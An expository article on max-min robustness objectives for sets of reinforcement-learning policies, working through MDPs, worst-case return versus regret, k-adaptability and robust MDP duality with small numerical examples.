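# Max-min robustness objectives for sets of policies

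## Policies, returns and families of perturbed environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, with numerical rewards as feedback. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Engineers usually train a policy in one environment, often a simulator, and then use it in another that differs slightly, perhaps because the load is heavier, a motor has worn or a road has closed. A policy that did very well in training can fail there. One remedy is to prepare several policies in advance and use whichever suits the environment that turns up. Max-min robustness objectives for sets of policies formalize this idea. The designer looks for a small set that still does well in its worst environment when the best policy in the set is used for each environment.

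### A small navigation task

A hiker at a trailhead wants to reach a hut. The short trail takes three moves and the long trail takes five. The hiker receives a reward of 10 on arrival and no other rewards.

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. In the hike, the states are positions on the map, the actions are steps forward or back along a trail, and every step succeeds with probability 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the hiker got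 there. From here on, "environment" and "MDP" mean the same thing.

A policy π, followed in an environment M, produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its expected discounted return, or return for short, is

J(π, M) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … )

where E takes the average over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy. The discount makes late rewards worth less. With γ = 0.9, the short trail returns 10 × 0.9² = 8.10 and the long trail 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. An optimal policy is one with the highest return, so here it takes the short trail. Some authors instead fix the number of steps and add up the rewards undiscounted; the ideas below carry over unchanged.

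### Chance and memory in a policy

The simplest policies are deterministic and memoryless, assigning one action to each state. There are finitely many of these, but the number grows fast with the number of states. A four-by-four grid with four actions has 4¹⁶ of them, about 4.3 billion. A randomised policy instead assigns probabilities to the actions, and a history-dependent policy depends on earlier events as well as the present state.

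In a single, fully specified MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal. Randomization and memory can help only when the environment is uncertain. Suppose a fallen tree may lie across either trail, just beyond its first stopping point and out of sight of the trailhead. If the hiker steps into the tree, he stays where he was. There are three possible environments: both trails open, the short one blocked, and the long one blocked.

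A deterministic memoryless policy that starts up the short trail must choose the same action every time the hiker is at the first stopping point. If the tree blocks that trail, "forward" leaves him pushing against it for ever, while "back" returns him to the trailhead, where he sets off up the short trail again. His return is 0 in both cases. The same holds for the long trail, so every policy of this kind has a return of 0 in at least one of the three environments. A hiker who tosses a fair coin at the trailhead and then keeps walking does better, with an expected return of 3.28 if the short trail is blocked and 4.05 if the long one is. A hiker with memory can do better still, because he can notice that his second step got him nowhere, walk back and take the long trail. He then reaches the hut on the eighth move, for a return of 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78.

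The last hiker's single policy contains two routes. Lutz and colleagues exclude history-dependent policies for this reason. Such a policy could infer from the observed transitions which environment it is in and then branch, so a limit on the number of prepared policies would restrict very little. They exclude randomised policies so that an exact algorithm has a finite space to search, though they concede that randomised policies might do better on some problems.

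### Perturbations

Perturbing an MDP means keeping its states and actions but changing something else, usually the transition probabilities (the dynamics) or the rewards. The fallen tree changes the dynamics, since the same step from the same place now has a different result. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) tests three such changes on simulated robots: an obstacle, an outside force on one joint, and motor failure at some joints. The set of actions stays the same when a motor fails, because the policy can still command the joint even though the command no longer moves it.

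Rewards can change while the dynamics stay the same. In a maintenance-scheduling problem that Lutz and colleagues use, a machine wears out in the same way in every environment and only the prices of repair and replacement vary, which is enough to change which policy is best.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, sorts practical disturbances into six kinds: changes in dynamics, in observations, in executed actions, in rewards or costs, in timing, and in the meaning or appearance of a scene. Several of these reduce to the two basic kinds. For example, if a simulator replaces the chosen action with a random one three times in ten, the effect is a new set of transition probabilities. Delay is harder to handle, because the next state then depends on an earlier command that the original state doesn't record. Adding the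 pending command to the state makes the problem an MDP again.

### Three ways to specify a family

Robustness is defined relative to an environment family, which is a set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different dynamics or rewards. Authors specify these families in three ways.

The simplest family of environments is a finite list, such as the three hiking environments. Lutz and colleagues use lists throughout, including seven layouts of holes on a frozen lake and five wind conditions beside a cliff (calm, or a wind from one of four directions that pushes the walker an extra cell a quarter of the time). With a finite list, one can in principle evaluate a policy in every environment.

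A second way to build a family of environments is to let physical parameters vary over continuous ranges. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues multiply the mass of the limbs by a factor between 0.81 and 1.17 and the friction by a factor between 0.38 and 1.06. Such a family is infinite, so a test can cover only a sample of it. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, test policies for balancing a pole on a cart at eight pole lengths, from a quarter of the normal length to double. Good results at all eight lengths make good results at the lengths in between likely but not certain.

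Finally, a family may consist of every MDP that meets some condition. The best-known case is the robust MDP, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes as an MDP whose transition probabilities belong to an uncertainty set instead of having exact values. Ghosh and colleagues start from a nominal model and include every model whose next-state probabilities lie within a distance σ of the nominal ones. This limit applies separately to each state and action, a property known as rectangularity. A larger σ means a larger family and a more cautious policy.

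Kumar and colleagues use a different condition. Their family contains an MDP if that MDP's optimal policy comes within ε of the best return in the training environment and produces the same trajectories in both environments. Suppose the training environment is the hike with both trails open. When the short trail is blocked, the optimal policy takes the long one. That policy loses 8.10 − 6.56 = 1.54 in training and follows the same route in both environments, so the blocked environment belongs to the family when ε is 2 but not when ε is 1. The condition captures detours well, but it excludes a change that leaves every route open and slows each step, because no policy that reaches the hut would then produce the same trajectory as before.

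### Scoring one policy over a family

A policy has a different return in each environment of the family, and three common methods reduce these returns to a single number.

- The **worst-case return** is the lowest return over the family: the minimum of J(π, M) over all M in it.
- The **average return** weights each environment by a probability and takes the mean.
- The **regret** in an environment M is J*(M) − J(π, M), where J*(M) is the optimal return in M. Over a family, one usually reports the largest regret.

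For the hike, with equal weights on the three environments, the figures are these.

| Policy | Both open | Short blocked | Long blocked | Worst case | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trail | 8.10 | 0 | 8.10 | 0 | 5.40 | 6.56 |
| Long trail | 6.56 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 | 4.37 | 8.10 |
| Fair coin at the trailhead | 7.33 | 3.28 | 4.05 | 3.28 | 4.89 | 4.05 |
| Short trail, turn back if blocked | 8.10 | 4.78 | 8.10 | 4.78 | 6.99 | 1.78 |

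The short trail has a higher average return than the coin, but the coin has a much higher worst-case return. The average also depends on weights that someone has to supply. If the short trail is blocked half the time and the other two cases share the rest equally, the long trail overtakes the short one, with an average of 4.92 to 4.05. The worst-case returns would stay the same because they don't depend on how likely each environment is. This makes the worst case convenient to use when the probabilities are unknown, but wastes that information when it is available.

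Regret answers a complaint about worst-case return. Add a fourth environment in which trees block both trails. Every policy now has a worst-case return of 0, and the measure can no longer tell a sensible hiker from one who never leaves the trailhead. Regret in the hopeless environment is 0 for everyone, so the last column stays as it was. Lutz and colleagues adopt regret for this sort of reason, citing earlier findings that it yields less conservative policies. The price is that one must first find the optimal return in every environment. A designer who needs a guaranteed floor, whatever was achievable, will still want the worst-case return. (In learning theory "regret" often means something else, a shortfall summed over the episodes of training, and Ghosh and colleagues use it in that sense.)

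### Why a good policy can fail after a small change

Training in a single environment M₀ optimizes only the return J(π, M₀). This objective does not include the policy's return with a closed trail or a weak motor, so an optimal policy keeps a safety margin for such events only if the margin also increases its return in M₀. When one tree closes the trail, the return of the hiker's optimal policy drops from 8.10 to 0, although a route with a return of 6.56 was always available.

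In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested the strongest robust method that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from a fixed dataset on Hopper, with each command delayed by one or two control steps (8 or 16 milliseconds). The delay reduced the score by about two-thirds. Their explanation is that a late command makes a balancing robot fall, whereas in many other tasks it would only slow the movement. Nobody has shown that these policies were optimal even without the delay, but the methods that trained them were designed for robustness, though to observation errors rather than delay.

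How far a policy's success rate falls when its environment changes depends heavily on whether its training covered the change. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from another benchmark, RoboTwin-Phys, in which randomised physics, together with changes to the table and the camera position, cut one pretrained robot policy's success rate from 91.8% to 44.2%. The paper notes that such policies execute their plans as if the physics of the training data still held. In *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), placing obstacles across a robot arm's usual path cut the best policy's success rate much less, from 70% to 61%. Half of that policy's training demonstrations had come from cluttered scenes.

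### When the environment becomes known

Nothing so far specifies when, if ever, anyone learns which environment in the family is the real one, and this determines whether having several policies is useful.

In the classical robust MDP, the designer commits to one policy without ever learning which environment is the true one, and the policy is then evaluated in its worst case. A hiker who must commit in this way to a deterministic memoryless policy cannot guarantee himself any reward.

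Now suppose a ranger at the trailhead tells him which trail is blocked. If he has prepared both routes, he picks the open one, and his return is never below 6.56. Lutz and colleagues study this situation, using the example of a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learns the actual layout from an on-site assessment just before the mission. Even if the team worked out an ideal plan at that point, it would have no time to teach it, rehearse it or have it approved, so it chooses among the plans it has already prepared.

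A policy can also be chosen by experiment, without anyone identifying the new environment. Kumar and colleagues allow a fixed number of trial episodes in that environment. They run each prepared policy for one episode and keep the one with the highest return. This works only if the trials are practical to run and the environment does not change between the trials and the final run.

The remaining option is to find out during the run, as the hiker with a memory does. He guarantees 4.78 instead of 6.56 because he walks into the tree first. Zhang and colleagues do something comparable for robot arms. Their method compares the motion that a command produced with the motion it should have produced, and corrects the next commands. Across eleven physical changes, this raised the average success rate of five pretrained policies from 27.8% to 62.9% without changing the policies. Adapting during the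 run is also the only option when the change comes after the start, because a choice among prepared policies, made once before the first action, comes too early to help. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) is a benchmark that shifts the camera or moves the target object while the robot is already acting, and all fourteen policies tested on it succeeded less often under these changes.

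## The objective: prepare a set, then use its best member

A designer who expects to learn the environment before the run, or to have a few trials in it, can prepare several policies and put off the choice among them. The problem is then which policies to prepare. Kumar and colleagues state it in one formula. Let Π stand for all the policies on offer and F for the environment family. They look for the set

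S* = arg max over S ⊆ Π [ min over M ∈ F ( max over π ∈ S of J(π, M) ) ]

"Arg max" means the S that makes the expression in square brackets largest. S is the policy set, and its members are the individual policies.

### Reading the formula from the inside out

A driver has three policies for crossing a mountain range. Policy A takes a tunnel, B takes a pass, and C takes a long road around the mountains. All three routes are open in environment M0, the tunnel is closed in M1, and the pass is closed in M2. For each environment, the table gives the return of each policy and, for each pair of policies, the return of whichever member does better there.

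| Prepared | M0 | M1 | M2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| A and C | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| B and C | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

For the set of A and B in environment M1, the innermost maximum is 9, the return of B, which is the best member there. This maximum represents the driver's choice on the day. The minimum is then taken over the environments while the set stays the same, and the result is called the set value. The best member of A and B returns 10, 9 and 10 across the environments, so their set value is 9. The outer maximum is the highest set value among all the candidate sets. Among the pairs, A and B have the highest set value, and the other two pairs each have 6.

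A and B work together because they fail in different environments, though each has a worst case of 0 on its own. C, the only policy a cautious designer would choose alone, adds nothing to them. A designer who started with C and then looked for a partner could not do better than 6, and one who chose by average return would pick A and earn nothing in M1.

### Who knows what, and when

Two of the three operations are maxima, but they cannot be merged because the minimum comes between them, and its position depends on what people know when they choose.

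Suppose the driver must pick a member before learning which road is shut. The minimum then moves to the inside:

max over S ( max over π ∈ S ( min over M ∈ F of J(π, M) ) )

Preparing a set doesn't help here, because the driver commits to one member anyway. The expression equals the single-policy robust value, which is the best worst-case return of any one policy. In the table, this value is 6.

Now suppose that the designer can wait to learn the environment before preparing anything. The minimum moves to the outside:

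min over M ∈ F ( max over S ( max over π ∈ S of J(π, M) ) )

The designer prepares the optimal policy for that environment, so the result is the smallest of the optimal returns 10, 9 and 10, which is 9. We can call this the full-information bound. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, the designer must commit to a set without knowing the environment, but the driver knows the environment when choosing a policy from the set.

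A driver who lacks this knowledge cannot make up for it by choosing randomly between A and B. If he takes A with probability p, his expected return is 9(1 − p) in M1, 10p in M2 and 9 + p in M0. The return in M0 is never the smallest. Raising p helps in M2 and hurts in M1, so the best guarantee comes where those two returns are equal, at p = 9/19. That guarantee is 90/19, or about 4.74, which is less than C's guarantee and less than the 9 that the pair guarantees a driver who knows which to choose.

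Adding C to the lottery doesn't help either. If M1 has weight 10/19 and M2 has weight 9/19, A and B each average 90/19 and C averages 6, so no lottery over the three can average more than 6, and none can return more than 6 in both environments. This is an instance of the minimax theorem. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the theorem to a policy that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, treating each possible team as an environment. For a finite number of teams and a policy that may randomise, the best guarantee equals the best average return under the least favourable probabilities over teams. In the mountain-road example, both values are 6. The pair's extra 3 points come entirely from knowing which road is shut.

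### Why the set needs a limit

As it stands, the formula has a trivial solution. Adding a member can't lower the best return in any environment, so the set of all policies is always optimal. Its set value is the full-information bound, because it contains an optimal policy for every environment.

Kumar and colleagues put no limit on the size of S. Theirs comes from the trial episodes: with k of them and one member run in each, members beyond the k-th would never get a trial. In their main experiments they train five members and allow five episodes, and they leave open how many policies a given situation needs. (Nor do they optimise the formula directly; they train one network to solve the task in several different ways.)

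Lutz and colleagues write the limit into the problem, so that S may have at most k members. Their reasons have to do with the cost of preparation, which remains even when computing is cheap. A hospital may have to validate each treatment protocol clinically, and a maintenance policy may require investment before anyone can carry it out. With such a limit, the best attainable set value is

V(k) = max over S with at most k members ( min over M ∈ F ( max over π ∈ S of J(π, M) ) )

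If the family has n environments, V(n) equals the full-information bound, since the designer can prepare one optimal policy for each. This argument does not extend to an infinite family. But if the designer uses only deterministic memoryless policies, V(k) still reaches the bound at some k because there are finitely many such policies, though that k may be very large.

### Between one policy and full information

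The set value can never leave the range between the two numbers that came from moving the minimum. For every k of at least 1,

max over π ( min over M of J(π, M) ) ≤ V(k) ≤ min over M ( max over π of J(π, M) )

or in words, single-policy robust value ≤ set value ≤ full-information bound.

For the left-hand inequality, let π₁ be the policy with the highest worst-case return. The set containing only π₁ is within the limit and its set value is that worst-case return, so the best set's value is at least as high.

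For the right-hand inequality, take any set S and any environment M. The best member of S cannot return more in M than M's optimal policy does. This is true in every environment, including the one with the smallest optimal return, so the set value of S cannot exceed the full-information bound. Since S was arbitrary, the same goes for the best set. (In an infinite family a minimum or maximum may not exist. Greatest lower bounds and least upper bounds then take their place, and the inequalities still hold.)

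The values also satisfy V(1) ≤ V(2) ≤ V(3) and so on, because a larger limit still permits every smaller set. On the mountain roads they are 6, 9 and 9, so two members already reach the bound. Two members are no longer enough if we add an environment N in which A and B return 7 and C returns 9. The value of A and B together drops to 7, no other pair gets above 6, and all three policies together still reach 9. The values are then 6, 7 and 9.

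A set of policies can raise the worst case only when the best single policy's worst-case return is below the highest return achievable in the harshest environment. For example, suppose the family contains only M0 and M1. Policy B returns 9 in both, and no policy can get more than 9 in M1, so adding a second policy can't raise the worst case.

The lower number also depends on what counts as a policy. On the hike, no deterministic memoryless policy guarantees more than 0, while the two trails together guarantee 6.56, which is the full-information bound. A hiker with memory can try the long trail first. If a tree blocks it, he is back at the trailhead after three moves and at the hut after six, for a return of 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. In the other two environments he gets 6.56. (Trying the short trail first guarantees only 4.78.) Once policies with memory are allowed, a second policy can add at most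 0.66 to the worst case, down from 6.56. Readers therefore need to know which single policies were included in the comparison before they can judge a reported benefit of policy sets.

### Return or regret

As on the hike, a hopeless environment makes worst-case return much less informative. If we add to M0, M1 and M2 a snowstorm, H, in which every policy returns 1, the single-policy robust value and the full-information bound both become 1. All three pairs also have the value 1, as does C alone, so a designer who prepares only C has maximized the objective.

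Lutz and colleagues use regret instead, and look for the set that attains

min over S with at most k members ( max over M ∈ F ( min over π ∈ S of [ J*(M) − J(π, M) ] ) )

The maxima and minima have changed places because regret is a loss. The optimal returns J* are 10, 9, 10 and 1, which gives these regrets:

| Prepared | M0 | M1 | M2 | H | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
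| B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The storm only adds a column of zeros, and A and B remain the best pair.

If every environment has the same optimal return, regret is that constant minus the return, and the two versions of the objective lead to the same sets. Otherwise, minimising regret may require a larger set. In the family of M0 and M1, B alone reaches the full-information bound but leaves a regret of 1 in M0, which can only be removed by adding A. The largest regret is zero only when the set contains an optimal policy for every environment.

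Worst-case return and regret can also rank sets in opposite orders. Suppose the storm affects the long road slightly less, so that C returns 2 in H while A and B still return 1. The pair A and C now has a set value of 2, against 1 for A and B, so a designer who uses worst-case return will prefer A and C. Compared with A and B, that pair returns one point more in the storm but three points less in M1. Regret favors A and B, whose largest regret is 1, against 3 for A and C.

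The right ranking depends on what the returns represent. Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case return where falling below some level is unacceptable, and give the example of minimising casualties in surgery. If a return of 1 means that the driver freezes to death and 2 means that he survives, a return of 1 is unacceptable even if little more was achievable. But if the returns are a haulage firm's profits, giving up three to gain one is hard to defend without some reason to expect storms.

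Another argument for regret concerns behaviour outside the worst environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimax regret criterion, which it credits to Savage (1951), to single policies. In one example, a simulated mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a policy that just runs to the corner does nearly as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. The paper shows that maximising worst-case return can still produce such a policy if some situations offer only a low return to any policy. Once a policy achieves at least that low return everywhere, doing better in other situations doesn't improve its score on the objective. Its regret, however, is large where it ignores cheese it could have reached.

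Regret has a similar weakness when some of it is unavoidable. If the driver may prepare only one policy, C is the best choice, with a largest regret of 4. A policy that returned 6 in M0, 5 in M1 and 6 in M2 would have the same largest regret, although it is worse than C in M1 and no better elsewhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes how learning can stop once the largest regret can fall no further, even if the policy could still improve in other environments. A second criterion can break such ties. In *A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning*, Qiu, Ajdari and colleagues (2025) prepare several radiation plans for one patient. They first find the best attainable worst case, then look for the best average among the choices that attain it.

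### From contingency plans to policy sets

Qiu and colleagues took their method from operations research, where the same objective appeared ten years before Kumar and colleagues' paper. Robust optimisation, which goes back to work by Soyster in 1973, seeks the single solution with the best worst-case performance. That solution can be far from optimal in the scenario that occurs, a loss called the price of robustness. One way to reduce this loss is to postpone part of the decision. A relief agency must decide now where to store its supplies, but it can choose delivery routes after the disaster, when it knows which roads are usable. Ideally it would have a separate plan for every scenario, but there may be infinitely many scenarios.

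In 2010 Bertsimas and Caramanis proposed limiting the number of plans. Under their scheme, finite adaptability or k-adaptability, the decision maker works out k second-stage plans in advance and uses the best of them once the scenario is known. Let x be the decision taken now, y₁ to yₖ the plans and ξ the scenario. The problem is

min over x, y₁, …, yₖ ( max over ξ ( min over i of cost(x, yᵢ, ξ) ) )

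This has the same form as the set objective, with costs in place of returns and an extra decision x that all the plans share. Subramanyam, Gounaris and Wiesemann (2018), in *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization*, give two reasons for interest in it. A few plans often come very close to full adaptability, and people already tend to prepare a few contingency plans rather than an optimal response to every possible future. They also list cases in which extra plans don't help. A single plan does as well as full adaptability if the possible plans and the possible scenarios both form convex sets (any weighted average of two members is also a member) and only the costs are uncertain.

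Buchheim and Kurtz (2016), in *Min–max–min robust combinatorial optimization*, dropped the shared decision x, so that the decision maker prepares k complete solutions. Their example is a parcel service that works out a few delivery tours once and picks the best one each morning for the day's traffic. They add that drivers accept tours more readily when the tours come from a small, familiar set. Apart from the change of sign, this is the set objective with tours in place of policies.

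Their smallest example shows how valuable a second solution can be. Two roads lead from one town to another, and their costs vary mostly in opposite directions. As the variation grows, the worst-case cost of the better road grows without limit, but if both are prepared, the worst-case cost never exceeds 1/3.

Buchheim and Kurtz also prove that if the scenarios form a convex set and costs are linear, choosing the best of k solutions after seeing the scenario is worth exactly as much as the best fixed mixture of k solutions. This equality doesn't hold on the mountain roads, where choosing between A and B was worth 9 and mixing them 4.74, because M0, M1 and M2 are three separate points. Suppose the family also contained environments whose returns were weighted averages of theirs. In the one made of 10/19 of M1 and 9/19 of M2, A and B would each return 90/19, so knowing the environment would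 not help the driver choose between them. C would still return 6 there, as it does everywhere, so the full-information bound would fall to 6 and no set could improve on C alone.

Whether a set is worth preparing can therefore depend on whether environments between the extremes are possible. A tunnel is usually open or shut, but a price can take any value between its extremes. In an MDP, averaging two reward functions averages every policy's return, but averaging two sets of transition probabilities generally does not.

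*Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (Kurtz, 2021) shows that, in the convex case, the best worst-case cost never rises as k grows, and stops falling by the time k equals the number of yes-or-no decisions in the problem, such as whether to use each road. This holds even if there are infinitely many scenarios. Finite lists like M0, M1 and M2 need separate treatment, which Buchheim and Kurtz gave in *Min-max-min Robust Combinatorial Optimization Subject to Discrete Uncertainty*.

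Qiu and colleagues' radiation plans belong to the finite case. Small errors in the patient's position, or in how far the proton beam travels, can leave part of the tumour with too little radiation. Preparing several plans instead of the usual single robust plan raised the worst-case minimum dose to the target region around the tumour by up to 4.52 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) on average over five patients with head and neck cancer. Qiu and colleagues assume that the clinic can tell which plan suits the day, and that it can learn the error in the beam's range, which current technology cannot yet measure exactly.

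Kumar and colleagues reach the objective differently, starting from the example of a person who has walked through a forest many times and remembers several paths, including slow ones. Their discussion of earlier work covers robust control, adversarial training and skill learning, but not k-adaptability. Lutz and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Andriushchenko and colleagues that addresses a problem close to the k-adaptable one. It divides a family of MDPs into groups and, for each group, finds one policy that reaches a goal with a required probability. The required performance is fixed in advance, and the number of policies depends on it. In the mountain-road example, a required return of 6 would take one policy, and a return of 9 would take two.

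Lutz and colleagues fix the number of policies and optimise performance. They build explicitly on the work in operations research and, to their knowledge, are the first to apply k-adaptability to general uncertain MDPs. They assume that the designer has a complete list of the possible environments, whereas Kumar and colleagues train in only one.

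## One policy for every environment: robust MDPs and adversarial training

A designer who can prepare only one policy can guarantee at most V(1), the single-policy robust value. This problem is much older than the one for sets. Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. The subject grew after Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that dynamic programming still works if the uncertainty is rectangular. If it is, preparing more policies can't raise the worst-case return above V(1).

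### The robust Bellman update

With known rewards and an uncertainty set U of transition probabilities P, the aim in a robust MDP is to find the policy that attains

max over π ( min over P ∈ U of J(π, P) )

The uncertainty is rectangular if each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and U contains every combination of choices from these sets.

The standard method for an ordinary MDP gives each state a value v(s), the highest return obtainable from there onwards. It starts from a guess and improves it by repeating the Bellman update. For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state, and it keeps the total of the best action. The robust version adds a minimum:

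new v(s) = max over a [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p ∈ U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each state and action, the calculation finds the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest average next value. It discounts that average, adds the reward, and keeps the highest result among the actions. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting guess. Choosing the best action in every state then gives an optimal robust policy, which is deterministic and memoryless.

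The only extra computation compared with an ordinary MDP is the search for the worst distribution. If U(s, a) is a list of K distributions, the computation grows by a factor of K. Nilim and El Ghaoui also treat sets built from data. They count how often each action led to each next state, then keep every distribution under which those counts are sufficiently likely. For such sets, the search reduces to a problem in one variable, and robustness increases the total computation by only a logarithmic factor.

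Suppose a hiker is standing beside a stream. He can go to a hostel, which is worth 4 to him, or try to reach a hut worth 10. To reach the hut he must ford the stream and then climb a slope, and if he fails at either he goes home with 0. Meltwater cuts his chance of fording the stream to one half on the warmest days, and ice cuts his chance of climbing the slope to one half on the coldest days.

The update, shown here without the discount, works backwards from the hut. In the worst case for the slope, the hiker has a 50% chance of getting 10, so the value at the foot of the slope is 5. In the worst case for the ford, he has a 50% chance of reaching the foot of the slope, so the value of trying the ford is 2.5. The hostel has a higher value, 4, so the robust policy goes there.

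### When one unknown affects several choices

That policy is too cautious, because no day is both the warmest and the coldest. The slope is safe when the ford is at its worst, and vice versa. The hiker who heads for the hut can therefore expect 5 at either extreme. If both chances change steadily with the temperature, he can expect a little more on the days in between.

The update went wrong because it computed the value of 5 at the foot of the slope for a cold day, then used it to value the ford on a warm day. A state's value doesn't indicate which temperature it was computed for. Getting the right answer requires evaluating the whole route at each temperature and then comparing the results. This is easy for one hiker and two obstacles, but in general the computation can no longer proceed one state at a time.

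There is also no good general substitute. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) report in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that, for an arbitrary uncertainty set, deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return reaches a given level is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that the best policy may also need both randomisation and memory.

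An intermediate condition, called s-rectangularity, keeps the unknowns in different states independent but allows those of different actions in the same state to depend on each other. In each state, the update then chooses probabilities for all the actions together and takes the minimum over all their transition distributions jointly (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023, *Beyond discounted returns*). If the uncertainty set is convex, some memoryless policy is still optimal, but it may have to randomise. When a single unknown helps one action and harms another, a mixture of the two can have a better worst case than either.

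### Why rectangular uncertainty makes extra members useless

For rectangular uncertainty, Nilim and El Ghaoui state a duality theorem:

max over π ( min over P ∈ U of J(π, P) ) = min over P ∈ U ( max over π of J(π, P) )

The left side is the single-policy robust value, and the right side is the full-information bound. For the proof, suppose the robust update has converged to values v. Let π* be the policy that takes the best action in every state, and let P* be the environment that combines the worst distribution for each state and action.

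Policy π* returns at least v in every environment. If we value the next state by v, the policy's first step yields at least v on average, because v is computed with the worst distribution at each state. The same holds for every later step. In P*, no policy can return more than v, because v satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that environment. So the left-hand side is at least v and the right-hand side is at most v. The left-hand side can never exceed the right, so both equal v.

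Rectangularity is needed at the step of the proof that uses P* as a member of the family. For the hiker, P* is a day with both a flooded ford and an icy slope. If the family contains that day, the best anyone can do on it is the hostel's 4, whether or not he has seen the forecast.

The theorem also assumes that the states and actions are finite, that the future is discounted or the number of steps is fixed, and that each U(s, a) contains its own worst distribution (a closed set always does). The sets need not be convex. The policy may have a memory, but this doesn't help, because P* is an ordinary MDP. If the horizon is infinite and the future is discounted, it also makes no difference whether nature chooses one environment permanently or chooses again at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui found the fixed choice hard to analyse when the number of steps is limited, so they used the changing one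 as an approximation. The gap between the two shrinks geometrically as the number of steps grows.

The value of the best set of k policies, V(k), lies between the single-policy robust value and the full-information bound. These are equal here, so V(k) is the same for every k, and the designer loses no worst-case return by preparing only one policy.

In the mountain-road example, the advantage disappears if the family of environments is rectangular. A and B together had a set value of 9 because the tunnel and the pass were never closed at the same time. Their closures affect different state-action pairs, so a rectangular family that allows each closure must also allow both at once. In the environment where both are closed (M3), A and B return 0 and C, the long road, returns 6. C alone therefore guarantees 6, and no set can guarantee more.

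Adding policies to the set can still lower regret. C alone has a largest regret of 4. The best pair is now A and C, whose largest regret is 3, in M1. All three policies together have zero regret. A designer who has only a rectangular model may therefore still have a reason to prepare a set, but the set can't raise the guaranteed return.

### One unknown or many: the actuator

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), gives an example whose result depends on whether the actions share an unknown parameter. An actuator, the part of a machine that produces movement, slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The operator can choose among nine settings c, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8. An attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)², so a setting works best when it matches the slip. For a single attempt without discounting,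 the return is this probability.

If one p must serve all settings, the best choice is 1/2. The slip can differ from it by at most 1/2, so the probability of success is at least 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. If the operator instead prepares 0, 1/2 and 1 and uses the closest value once the slip is known, the distance is at most 1/4, and the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/16 = 15/16.

In the rectangular version, each setting has its own p. Nature can then give settings 1/2 and 1 a slip of 0, setting 0 a slip of 1, and so on. In this environment, setting 1/2 succeeds with probability 3/4 and every other setting does worse, so the full-information bound is 3/4.

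| Settings prepared | Guarantee with one shared p | Guarantee with a separate p for each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/16 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 63/64 | 3/4 |
| All nine | 255/256 | 3/4 |

Engelen and colleagues measure their sets by regret. With a shared p, the largest regret is 1/4 for the single setting, 1/16 for three settings and 1/64 for five. With separate slips, it stays at 1/4 for every set that contains 1/2 and omits at least one other setting, because nature can make the missing setting perfect and all the prepared ones as bad as possible. Preparing a few more settings therefore doesn't help in this case, even when sets are measured by regret.

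The actuator has only one decision state, so a shared p satisfies s-rectangularity automatically, but duality still fails because the uncertainty set is not convex. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with s-rectangular uncertainty, the maximum and minimum can be swapped if the policy may randomise and the uncertainty set is convex. Averaging the actuator's environments with p = 0 and p = 1 would give one in which settings 0 and 1 each succeed half the time and setting 1/2 succeeds three-quarters of the time. No single value of p produces this environment, though a slip that jumped at random between 0 and 1 before each attempt would. Adding it to the family lowers the full-information bound to 3/4 and removes the benefit of a set. Preparing several settings helps because the slip stays fixed long enough to be identified.

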